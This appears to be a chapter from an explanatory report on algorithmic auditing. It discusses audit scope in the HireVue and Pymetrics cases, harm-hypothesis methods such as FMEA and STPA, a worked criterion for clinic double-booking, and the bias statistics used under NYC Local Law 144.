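A review published in August 2026 suggests that researchers have proposed more audits of whole systems than they have carried out. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on AI audits that consider system integration, meaning how a system's parts work together and with their surroundings. Thirty-eight of these propose or outline a method instead of applying an existing one. Healthcare is the most common field, with 20 documents, followed by hiring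 with seven.

Davis and colleagues identify three places where integration can fail, and give a hospital example of each:

- Between components of one system, as when the transfer of patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors.
- Between a system and its setting, as when physicians work a diagnostic tool's recommendations into their triage of patients.
- Between AI systems, as when a commercial language model's summaries of patient records feed a model that predicts clinical risk.

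The health plan's language model and claims-review model are a pair of the last kind, which the literature covers least well. Only 17 of the 58 documents deal with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Those 17 tend to assess either the underlying model or the finished product, and the companies responsible for each rarely work together to trace a fault from one to the other.

Even in this selected group, most documents measure familiar things. Forty assess technical performance, six assess compatibility (whether the connected parts work properly together), five assess completeness (whether a process has all the parts it needs), and four assess oversight (whether someone has clear authority over decisions and uses it). Davis and colleagues also found that some authors equate a model's accuracy with the performance of the whole system. In the health plan, that would mean reporting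 the 4% error rate as if it were the 5%.

These counts cover published proposals and studies, so they don't measure how often commercial auditors set wide boundaries. The searches date from November 2024, so they miss the two years of work since then on products built around general-purpose models.

### The HireVue audit

An early commercial audit shows how much an audit's boundary can matter once the results become public. HireVue sells video interviews and assessments to employers. In April and May 2020, it had its software audited by ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* is dated December 2020.

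ORCAA examined one use case, HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded answers and games on eight qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA interviewed HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the system could fail them.

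This broad questioning revealed a problem outside the scoring model. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little to score, so a test of the algorithm's scores alone would have excluded these candidates. Analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate of human review differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue then began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in human review rates.

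The audit did not cover custom assessments, which HireVue builds around an employer's own measures, such as sales. ORCAA checked whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, not whether high scorers do the job well. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's statements about which fixes were complete.

HireVue was also changing the system during this period. It had stopped building facial-movement features into new models but was removing them from existing models only as each came up for annual review. Two employers could therefore have been using different versions of the product when ORCAA examined it.

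#### How HireVue described it

ORCAA wrote that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, but HireVue (2021) called it "a representative use case" in its press release of 12 January 2021. In the post *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist also called the case representative, though complex and challenging (Zuloaga, 2021).

The release also changed one word in ORCAA's main finding. In a report about one kind of assessment, ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The release replaced "the" with "HireVue" in brackets, so a reader could take the finding to cover everything the company sold. An auditor can guard against this by naming the product and population in the sentence most likely to be quoted.

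HireVue rejected the criticism that followed. Zuloaga told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that the company had been open to any type of audit, that ORCAA had asked for a single use case, and that the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. HireVue also said that it had made the report available and that its release specified the scenario. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied to VentureBeat that the company had mischaracterised the results. These replies answer the charge that HireVue hid the audit's boundary, but they don't explain why it called the case representative when its auditor had declined to.

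In *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution makes the broader objection that ORCAA examined documents without independently analysing HireVue's data or models. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had not limited access and that ORCAA's approach focused on how the algorithm affected people.

Engler preferred an audit of another hiring company, Pymetrics, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined documents, data and source code for seven models, some chosen at random from recent clients, and did not tell the company in advance what the examination would involve. That audit was also narrow. Davis and colleagues note that it covered only one product because the researchers lacked access to the company's other tools.

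### Who sets the boundary when the client pays

HireVue and its auditor both say they negotiated the boundary of the company's audit. The auditor wanted to examine one use case and encouraged the company to choose a difficult one. The client still has the stronger position in such negotiations because it decides whether an audit happens. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost audit jobs because lawyers feared finding a problem the company couldn't fix.

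Clients' motives also affect what they ask auditors to examine. In interviews for *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023), auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm said that clients mainly wanted assurance to manage stakeholders and reputation. A client with that aim has little reason to nominate its most doubtful system for audit.

The usual order of work can narrow an audit further. In the KPMG process described in Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, the auditor defines the scope and criteria before analysing the risks, so the audit may leave out risks unrelated to those criteria. Sewandono proposes asking the people affected to rank possible topics before the auditor writes the audit questions. In a trial on Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system, this produced questions about privacy, transparency and fairness.

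A law such as New York City's can limit the client's choice of scope. HireVue commissioned another audit in 2023 that followed the city's proposed rules. According to HireVue (2023), that audit covered several job levels and use cases but tested for bias only by race, gender and the two combined. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who studied 116 audits under the city's law, note that even some auditors say such audits are not holistic evaluations.

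An auditor who depends on the client's fee can still refuse terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the audit firm Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication. As a further safeguard, Engler suggests letting the auditor draw a random sample of the vendor's models, if necessary from each type separately. The hospital group could adapt this by letting its managers nominate the claims-review model, adding the sepsis alert under the severity floor, and having the auditor pick a third system at random from the rest of the inventory.

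## How auditors identify harms and turn them into tests

Suppose the no-show predictor is drawn at random from the hospital group's inventory. It estimates how likely each patient is to miss an appointment, and the clinic books two patients into one slot when it expects one of them not to come. The auditor has to work out who this could harm and how, then turn the most serious possible harms into tests that the system can fail.

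### Where harm hypotheses come from

A harm hypothesis is a specific guess about how a system could hurt someone, such as "patients without a car wait longer". Auditors often start with the law because the client has to comply with it. Legal duties are worded fairly precisely and sometimes come with a ready-made statistic, such as selection rates in hiring. But an audit based only on legal duties would miss any harm that no rule forbids. US anti-discrimination law, for example, covers race, sex and disability, but generally not car ownership.

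Past incidents show what has gone wrong elsewhere. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that matches new AI products with 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies. The tool first compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology, the industry and the intended users. When 21 people familiar with AI tried it, they raised many other considerations, so the researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

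The first version recorded a product's users but not the other people it might harm. This gap is serious because *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents with generative AI harm people who did not choose to use it. Incident collections also miss harms that nobody recognizes, such as a long wait that a patient has no reason to blame on software.

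Interviews can uncover causes that records omit. Low-income patients in *Using a human-centered, mixed methods approach to understand the patient waiting experience* said they missed appointments because attending meant losing pay or leaving relatives unattended. A scheduling database would show only a missed visit. But patients can't report what they don't observe, such as how long other people waited.

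The choice of interviewees matters too. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, warn that experts' own biases may narrow the list of harms, while laypeople may think of everyday consequences that experts overlook. They use a taxonomy that Renee Shelby and colleagues published in 2023, which sorts harms into five groups:

- lost opportunities or resources, such as a job or medical care;
- worse service for some groups;
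- harm to people's relationships, autonomy, privacy or well-being;
- stereotyping or erasure of a group;
- damage to society or the environment.

A list like this can remind an auditor of a category of harm that the client never mentioned, but it doesn't explain how the harm would arise in a particular system. Tantalaki and colleagues therefore ask people to link harms to specific causes, such as training data that underrepresent a group or the use of a tool in a setting it wasn't designed for.

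### Walking through the decision

An auditor can also follow a decision from its first input to its last consequence. Safety engineers have two established methods for this.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team breaks a process into steps and lists how each step could fail, along with the cause, the effect and any check that might catch it. The team then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores. The combined score has the same flaws as the hospital group's severity-times-likelihood scores, but the list of failures is useful without it.

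Such lists can have large gaps. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared three years of incident reports with the lists of two hospital teams in England that had analysed the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result for lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, where the analysis failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents.

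Both comparisons concern ordinary hospital work, not AI, and incident reports are an imperfect measure because they include only what staff noticed and chose to report. Still, each source caught failures that the other missed. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a reporting system that adds new incidents to the FMEA database, partly to compensate for subjective expert ratings.

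The other method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that people want to avoid. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback they receive. For each action, the analyst considers whether taking it, failing to take it or taking it at the wrong time could cause harm, and what circumstances could lead to that. An STPA of the antibiotics would have prompted the teams to think about omitted doses, because looking for missing actions is a standard part of the method.

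*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems, including one that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. In a system like that, an analyst might find that doctors order no test when there is no alert, because they have learned to take silence as a sign that the baby is well. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, but STPA takes time. For another of the three systems, which doses insulin, the lead researcher met developers monthly for eight months.

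In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), 30 industry practitioners gave their first impressions of two safety engineering methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA). They noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with an AI system. They found STPA better in this respect, but worried that its diagrams oversimplify social relationships. They also doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. When describing their existing risk assessments, some worried about who takes part, since the participants decide what counts as a risk. The study did not test which method finds more harms.

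### Kinds of harm

Sorting hypotheses by kind helps because different harms need different evidence. With the no-show predictor, an auditor might consider seven kinds.

| Kind of harm | Example | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | The clinic double-books someone who reliably attends | Predictions compared with attendance |
| Unequal errors | The predictor overstates one group's risk more than another's | The same comparison for each group |
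| Unequal access | One group waits longer, even though the predictions are accurate | Waiting times for each group |
| A tool that doesn't measure what it claims | The score barely relates to whether people attend | How well the score separates attenders from non-attenders |
| Loss of appeal | Patients can't correct a score they don't know about | Notices to patients and records of corrections |
| Privacy loss | The predictor uses a patient's religion | The list of inputs and what the clinic told patients |
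| Effects across deployers | A patient gets poor slots at every clinic that uses the product | Pooled records from several clinics |

Several of these can occur together, as in a commercial model from Epic, a US supplier of health records software, that predicts which patients will miss appointments. More than 142 healthcare organisations use it. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's first version on 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in Texas. When a patient who missed an appointment was compared with one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

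The model's errors also differed by race. It predicted about 14% fewer no-shows among Black patients than occurred, and about 27% more among a mixed group of patients from smaller racial groups or with no recorded race. An auditor needs to know how the clinic uses the score to tell which group it could harm. If the clinic uses it to decide whom to call with reminders, Black patients may get fewer calls than they need. If the clinic uses it to double-book appointments, the mixed group may get more than its share of double-booked slots.

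A single clinic may have too few patients from a small group to notice such an error, even if it recurs at many other clinics. The supplier, or a regulator with access to several clinics' records, is better placed to find it.

Inputs that look harmless to the scheduling department can also cause privacy loss. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) describes a US health system that was supplied with a no-show model that used ethnicity, religion, financial class and body mass index. The health system tried the model for reminders but rejected it for overbooking on equity grounds.

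### Criteria an outsider can check

A hypothesis or a legal duty is still too vague to test. Lam and colleagues address this with a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor determines whether a system complies with a law or other standard. The auditor splits the standard into conditions that together amount to compliance. For each condition, the auditor must be able to form an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can realistically get.

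Lam and colleagues turned New York City's law on hiring tools into 14 criteria. Eight concern the statistics and require the company to define the tool, describe the data, say which outcomes count as positive and negative, and disclose each disadvantaged group's impact ratio. The other six concern governance and risk assessment, which the law doesn't mention. One sub-criterion requires that the person or body responsible for addressing bias have influence over changes to the product. An auditor can check whether a committee's charter lets it block a release and whether it has ever done so, whereas "good governance" alone would be a matter of opinion.

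The method is modelled on financial auditing, in which a company prepares its accounts and an outsider gives an opinion on whether they contain significant misstatements. In Lam and colleagues' version for New York, the company does the analysis and submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor forms a preliminary opinion, then checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by reading communication logs or watching staff rerun a calculation. As in finance, the criteria are public, so readers can see what the opinion covers.

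Financial auditors have settled accounting standards and four defined types of opinion, including a formal refusal to give one. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no widely accepted equivalent. They also disclose that they all work for BABL AI, which sells these audits.

The 14 criteria mainly establish that the company measured the gap between groups competently and that someone is responsible for it. None of them sets a maximum gap, so a tool can meet all 14 and still have large effects. The city's law doesn't require a tool to pass, either. An auditor who wants to know whether the gap is acceptable also needs a threshold.

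### From double-booking to a testable criterion

Research on overbooking shows how an accurate prediction can lead to unequal treatment. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. They showed that standard scheduling methods would make Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. This can happen even when the software has no data on patients' race.

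*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the most efficient schedule puts the patients least likely to attend into a double-booked slot or the slot right after it. These patients then have to wait if more people turn up than the clinic expected.

Suppose each appointment takes 30 minutes, everyone who attends is on time, and each of these three patients has a 60% chance of attending. A patient who attends the double-booked slot has a 60% chance of finding the other one there and goes second in half of those cases, so the average wait is 9 minutes. The patient in the next slot waits 30 minutes if both of the others attend, which happens 36% of the time, so the average wait is 10.8 minutes. An auditor who looked only at double-booked slots would therefore miss the patient with the longest average wait.

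#### The harm path

The hospital group's auditor suspects that something similar happens to patients with poor transport:

1. A patient without a car relies on an infrequent bus and misses some appointments.
2. The clinic records the missed visits but not the reason.
3. The predictor gives the patient a high risk of not attending.
4. The scheduling software puts the patient in a double-booked slot or the one after it.
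5. More patients attend than the clinic expected, and this patient has to wait.
6. The patient misses the bus home, loses pay or leaves before seeing anyone.

If the clinic records that early departure as a missed visit, the patient's predicted risk may rise again.

Evidence supports parts of this path. In *Transportation barriers to care among frequent health care users*, a survey of 323 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, 18.3% had missed care in the past year because of transport problems and 16.4% had arrived more than 20 minutes late. People with a household vehicle reported fewer such problems. The work on overbooking supports steps 3 to 5, but its evidence concerns race rather than transport. The auditor has to find out whether the whole path holds for transport at this clinic.

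#### Outcome, comparison group and threshold

The main outcome is how many minutes a patient waits, counted from the appointment time or the patient's arrival, whichever is later. This way, the clinic isn't held responsible for time added because a patient arrived early or late, for example because of the bus schedule. A second outcome is the share of patients who wait more than an hour or leave unseen, because the patients with the worst experience could otherwise be missing from the average. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* used waits of more than an hour in a similar way, with records from 42,795 patients at a children's hospital.

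The comparison group is patients with reliable transport who attend the same clinic for the same type of appointment. The auditor should not also match patients on predicted risk. Poor transport raises a patient's predicted risk, which leads to a bad appointment slot, so comparing only patients with equal predicted risk would hide most of the effect under investigation.

The auditor can then write the criterion: patients without reliable transport wait, on average, no more than 10% longer than the comparison group. The 10% limit is a judgement that the hospital group and patients' representatives should make before anyone sees the results. Research can show what is achievable. Shanklin and colleagues report how four changes to the scheduling method affected the racial gap and schedule quality, a measure that combines patients' waiting with clinicians' idle time and overtime.

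| Change to the method | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone as equally likely to attend | None | 14% |
| Predict without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Removing socio-economic data left a gap because patients' past no-shows still correlate with race. The last option worked best, but it requires the clinic to use race in scheduling, which some clinics may be unwilling to do. These results concern race, and another clinic's results could differ. Still, they give the auditor reason to doubt a client who says that efficient scheduling makes a 30% gap unavoidable.

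Suppose the comparison group waits 20 minutes on average, so the criterion allows a gap of two minutes. If patients without reliable transport wait 26 minutes on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from four to eight minutes, the clinic fails. If the gap were one minute, with an interval from minus three to five, the data would be insufficient to decide, and the auditor should say so instead of passing the clinic.

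A failed criterion doesn't prove that double-booking caused the gap. If the gap is only one minute in sessions without double-booking, the practice probably accounts for about five of the six minutes, provided both kinds of session serve similar patients. Assigning sessions at random would give stronger evidence.

#### The data needed

For each appointment, the auditor needs the scheduled time, the arrival time, the time a clinician saw the patient and the final status, including "left without being seen". The auditor also needs the predicted risk, the software version and a record of which slots the clinic double-booked.

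The hospital group may have no record of how patients travel. It could ask everyone when they book, because a waiting-room survey would miss people who don't arrive. Car ownership by postcode is an easier substitute, but it will misclassify many individuals. Insurance auditors face the same problem when they infer race.

### Fixed criteria and open-ended inquiry

The waiting-time criterion doesn't test whether the clinic should double-book at all, so a clinic could meet it even if calling high-risk patients would be a better use of its predictions. Double-booking is still a use of these tools; *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, for instance, presents a no-show model intended for it. Yet a review that Flagel cites found only very low-certainty evidence that model-guided overbooking reduces no-shows, while phone calls to high-risk patients cut them by a median of 39% across three trials.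 In another randomised study, calls reduced no-shows from 42% to 36% among Black patients and from 36% to 33% overall, which narrowed the racial gap.

Lam and colleagues support fixed criteria but accept part of the main objection to them. They warn that an audit can become a box-ticking exercise when legal requirements are too restrictive, and that companies could study published criteria to game them. They argue that fixed criteria let readers see what the auditor tested and compare systems, and let auditors examine many systems consistently. A client also can't easily argue away a failure if it agreed to the threshold in advance.

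Open-ended inquiry has found problems that no criterion covered. For example, ORCAA's interviews led HireVue to look at how it handled very short answers. But the results depend heavily on who looks and for how long. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues in the 2022 interviews that the difficulty lay in "unknown unknowns". Two competent auditors could return different lists for the same tool, and a reader can't tell whether a list is short because the system is safe or because the auditor missed problems.

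The criterion audit includes some open-ended inquiry, since a company must show that it has identified the relevant risks of bias. In the New York version, however, the company searches for these risks and the auditor judges the quality of the search, so both can miss a harm that the company did not think of.

It is better for the auditor to run the open search for harms first, with affected people involved, and then settle the criteria before testing. Some criteria should stay the same across years and clients so that results are comparable, while others can be specific to the system. If the auditor discovers a new harm during testing, they can describe it in the report without a pass or fail, and the next audit can include a criterion for it. The hospital group's auditor would then test waiting times every year and report separately that there is better evidence for reminder calls than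 for double-booking.

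## Hiring: measuring who is screened out

New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) settles some of the choices that an auditor of hiring tools would otherwise have to make. It forbids employers and employment agencies to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. An auditor can correctly do every calculation the law requires and still miss a large gap between groups, mainly because the rules let auditors combine applicants for quite different jobs.

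### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that turns information about a candidate into a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city agency that enforces the law gave this last phrase a narrow meaning. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the test only if the employer does one of the following:

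- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- lets the output overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight. It would cover the résumé ranker that sorted 400 applications for a recruiter who read only the top 50, if the job were in New York, because the employer relied on the ranking alone to reject the other 350 people. If the recruiter had read all 400 applications and given the ranking no more weight than work experience, the employer could conclude that it needed no audit.

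The law also does not cover the stage of hiring before people apply. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, excludes tools that search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because a "candidate" is someone who has already applied for a specific job.

An employer with a covered tool must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The employer is responsible for complying, though the vendor may commission the audit. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

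### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

If a tool passes some candidates forward and stops others, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group:

selection rate = applicants in the group who move forward ÷ all applicants in the group

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates a scoring rate:

scoring rate = applicants in the group who score above the median ÷ all applicants in the group

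Either rate then produces an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The combined figures can reveal a gap that the separate ones understate. In an invented example in the city's rule, a tool that scores "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women.

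The scoring rate can mislead when the employer's cut-off is not the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's. An auditor who knows the employer's real cut-off should also test at that cut-off.

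### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so readers usually compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold in US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

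An impact ratio also gives no indication of whether a gap could be due to chance. For that, auditors add a test of statistical significance. A common choice, which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply to real hiring data, is the two-sample z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the two groups had the same underlying chance of selection, z would be 1.96 or more, or −1.96 or less, about one time in 20.

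In the city's "culture fit" example, Hispanic applicants have the highest scoring rate. The impact ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants, both below four-fifths. But the gap is statistically significant only for the 40 White applicants (z ≈ 2.2), not for the 24 Asian applicants (z ≈ 1.6). The city does not require a significance test, and a reader of the published ratios would see two similar failures.

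In a large sample, even a small difference in pass rates can be statistically significant. If a tool passed 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, z would be about 4.5, but the impact ratio would be 0.98. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

Even together, the two measures can understate harm when a tool passes nearly everyone. A tool that passes 98% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.92, well above the limit, but it rejects members of the second group five times as often. Auditors who want to know who is screened out should also report rejection rates.

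### How pooling jobs can hide a gap

An audit under the city's rule must use historical data, meaning records of the tool's actual use, if enough exist. Several employers can pool their records, which helps when each has few applicants. An employer may rely on the resulting audit if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool before. The department says the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job.

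Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 for Black applicants | 4.4 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.57 for White applicants | 4.3 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

For job A, the combined selection rate is 65%, so z is 0.30 ÷ √(0.65 × 0.35 × 0.02), or about 4.4. Each job shows adverse impact against one group, but the pooled figures show none. A Black applicant whom the tool rejected for job A does not benefit if it favors other Black applicants for job B.

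Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool passes 80% of both Black and White applicants for job C and 20% of both for job D. If 80 of 100 White applicants choose job C and the other 20 choose job D, while Black applicants do the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 68% for White applicants and 32% for Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.47, although the tool treated the groups alike in each job. So an auditor can't defend pooling as the cautious option. The federal guidelines apply the test job by job, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, whereas the worked example in the city's rule merges data from several employers.

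A published audit that pools data from several employers can reveal little about any one of them. Gerchick and colleagues found that the reports JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to contain results from the same analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much, if any, of an employer's own data an audit included.

### What the pooled Pymetrics figures hid

Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on 4,197,168 applications that the vendor Pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people submitted them for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential company information from the paper but not veto the findings.

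Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games, which are meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database by how they play. The researchers counted applicants who scored above 0.5 as recommended. On average, 58.2% of a position's applicants did. The researchers treated the rest as rejected because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications and employers were unlikely to read them all.

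When the researchers pooled all the data, the tool passed the four-fifths rule. It recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest rate was 90% of the highest. Pymetrics had reported a similar result in its own research.

The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race.

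| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction for multiple tests | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected set of positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who tried for at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
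| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The positions with adverse impact drew a disproportionate share of applications, so about a tenth of positions account for a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. The researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.

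Combining positions into broad occupations still hid most of the gaps, because the combined results were within the four-fifths limit in every occupation except architecture and engineering. Testing by sex alone would also have missed most of them, since only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men.

#### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Even if a tool had no real disparities, 772 tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 39 significant results by chance. Some of these would not fall below the four-fifths limit.

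Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts to 5%. It ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed arising by chance) and compares each p-value with a limit that rises along the ranking. With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the first and 0.0065 for the hundredth. The correction accepts the last test that meets its limit and every test ranked before it.

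The correction suits a study that searches a vendor's whole business for problems. It is less suitable for an employer with one job, because testing 771 other jobs doesn't weaken the evidence about that one. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected count of 136 may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose to investigate a particular employer. An auditor should decide which figure to use before seeing the results.

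#### When most applicants' race is unknown

Only 40.2% of the applicants in the Pymetrics data gave their race, and the researchers did not try to infer it for the rest. They expect their totals to be too low, because some affected applicants go uncounted and some positions have too few applicants of known race to test. The error in the percentages is harder to predict, because the true gap in a position could be larger or smaller than the measured one if applicants who state their race play the games differently from those who don't.

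New York's auditors also face missing demographic data, and the department bars them from inferring it. They must report how many people they left out. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included.

To show how much this could matter, they calculated the highest and lowest impact ratios that the missing people could produce. The same method can be applied to the city's example, in which 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants move forward, an impact ratio of 0.84. The sex or race of another 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had passed them all.

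Across the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under extreme assumptions about applicants whose demographic data was missing. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. The lower figure is more realistic, but it still leaves many apparently safe results in doubt.

### Why an earlier audit of Pymetrics was reassuring

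*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the Pymetrics audit that Engler preferred to HireVue's. The researchers audited seven models in the summer of 2020 and concluded that Pymetrics checked every model against the four-fifths rule before releasing it, as the company claimed.

Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University and paid in full before it saw the findings. Four of its employees are co-authors of the paper, though the audit team says those employees did not write or alter the methods or results. The contract, which is public, gave the company 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly.

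Only one of the seven models came with the data used to train and test it. The auditors confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also fed the system manipulated training data, as a dishonest client might, and could not get a biased model past the check. Nothing in the software stopped a Pymetrics data scientist from releasing an untested model, but the auditors judged the human safeguards reasonable because each data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and have a colleague review the work.

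Both studies can be right, because they tested the models on different people. The pre-release check used a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal proportions from each demographic group. Bommasani and colleagues used the people who applied for each position. Suppose White and Black players in the reference group play alike, but many of the White applicants for a trading job have worked as traders. If experienced traders play more like the client's current staff, the model will favour White applicants for that job, even though it passed the pre-release check.

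Checks on live models could catch this. Pymetrics told the auditors that it ran such checks, but the contract left them out of the audit's scope. The contract also excluded combinations of race and sex, which mattered because in the later data, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of that figure may come from the method, since comparing more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate.

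The Pymetrics findings may not apply to software that reads CVs, and they don't show whom the employers finally hired. Adverse impact alone also doesn't make a tool unlawful. An employer can defend the tool as necessary for the job, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. The federal government's approach is also uncertain, because a 2025 executive order put liability based on adverse impact under review.

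### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Bommasani and colleagues used the same data to follow people from one employer to the next, which no audit of a single employer can do. They found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance. If each position independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four. The researchers calculated the expected share using each position's own rejection rate and found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

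They then ran the same calculation on an earlier experiment, in which other economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of total rejection in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce, which supports the idea that a shared vendor links employers' decisions. But the comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether employers called applicants back.

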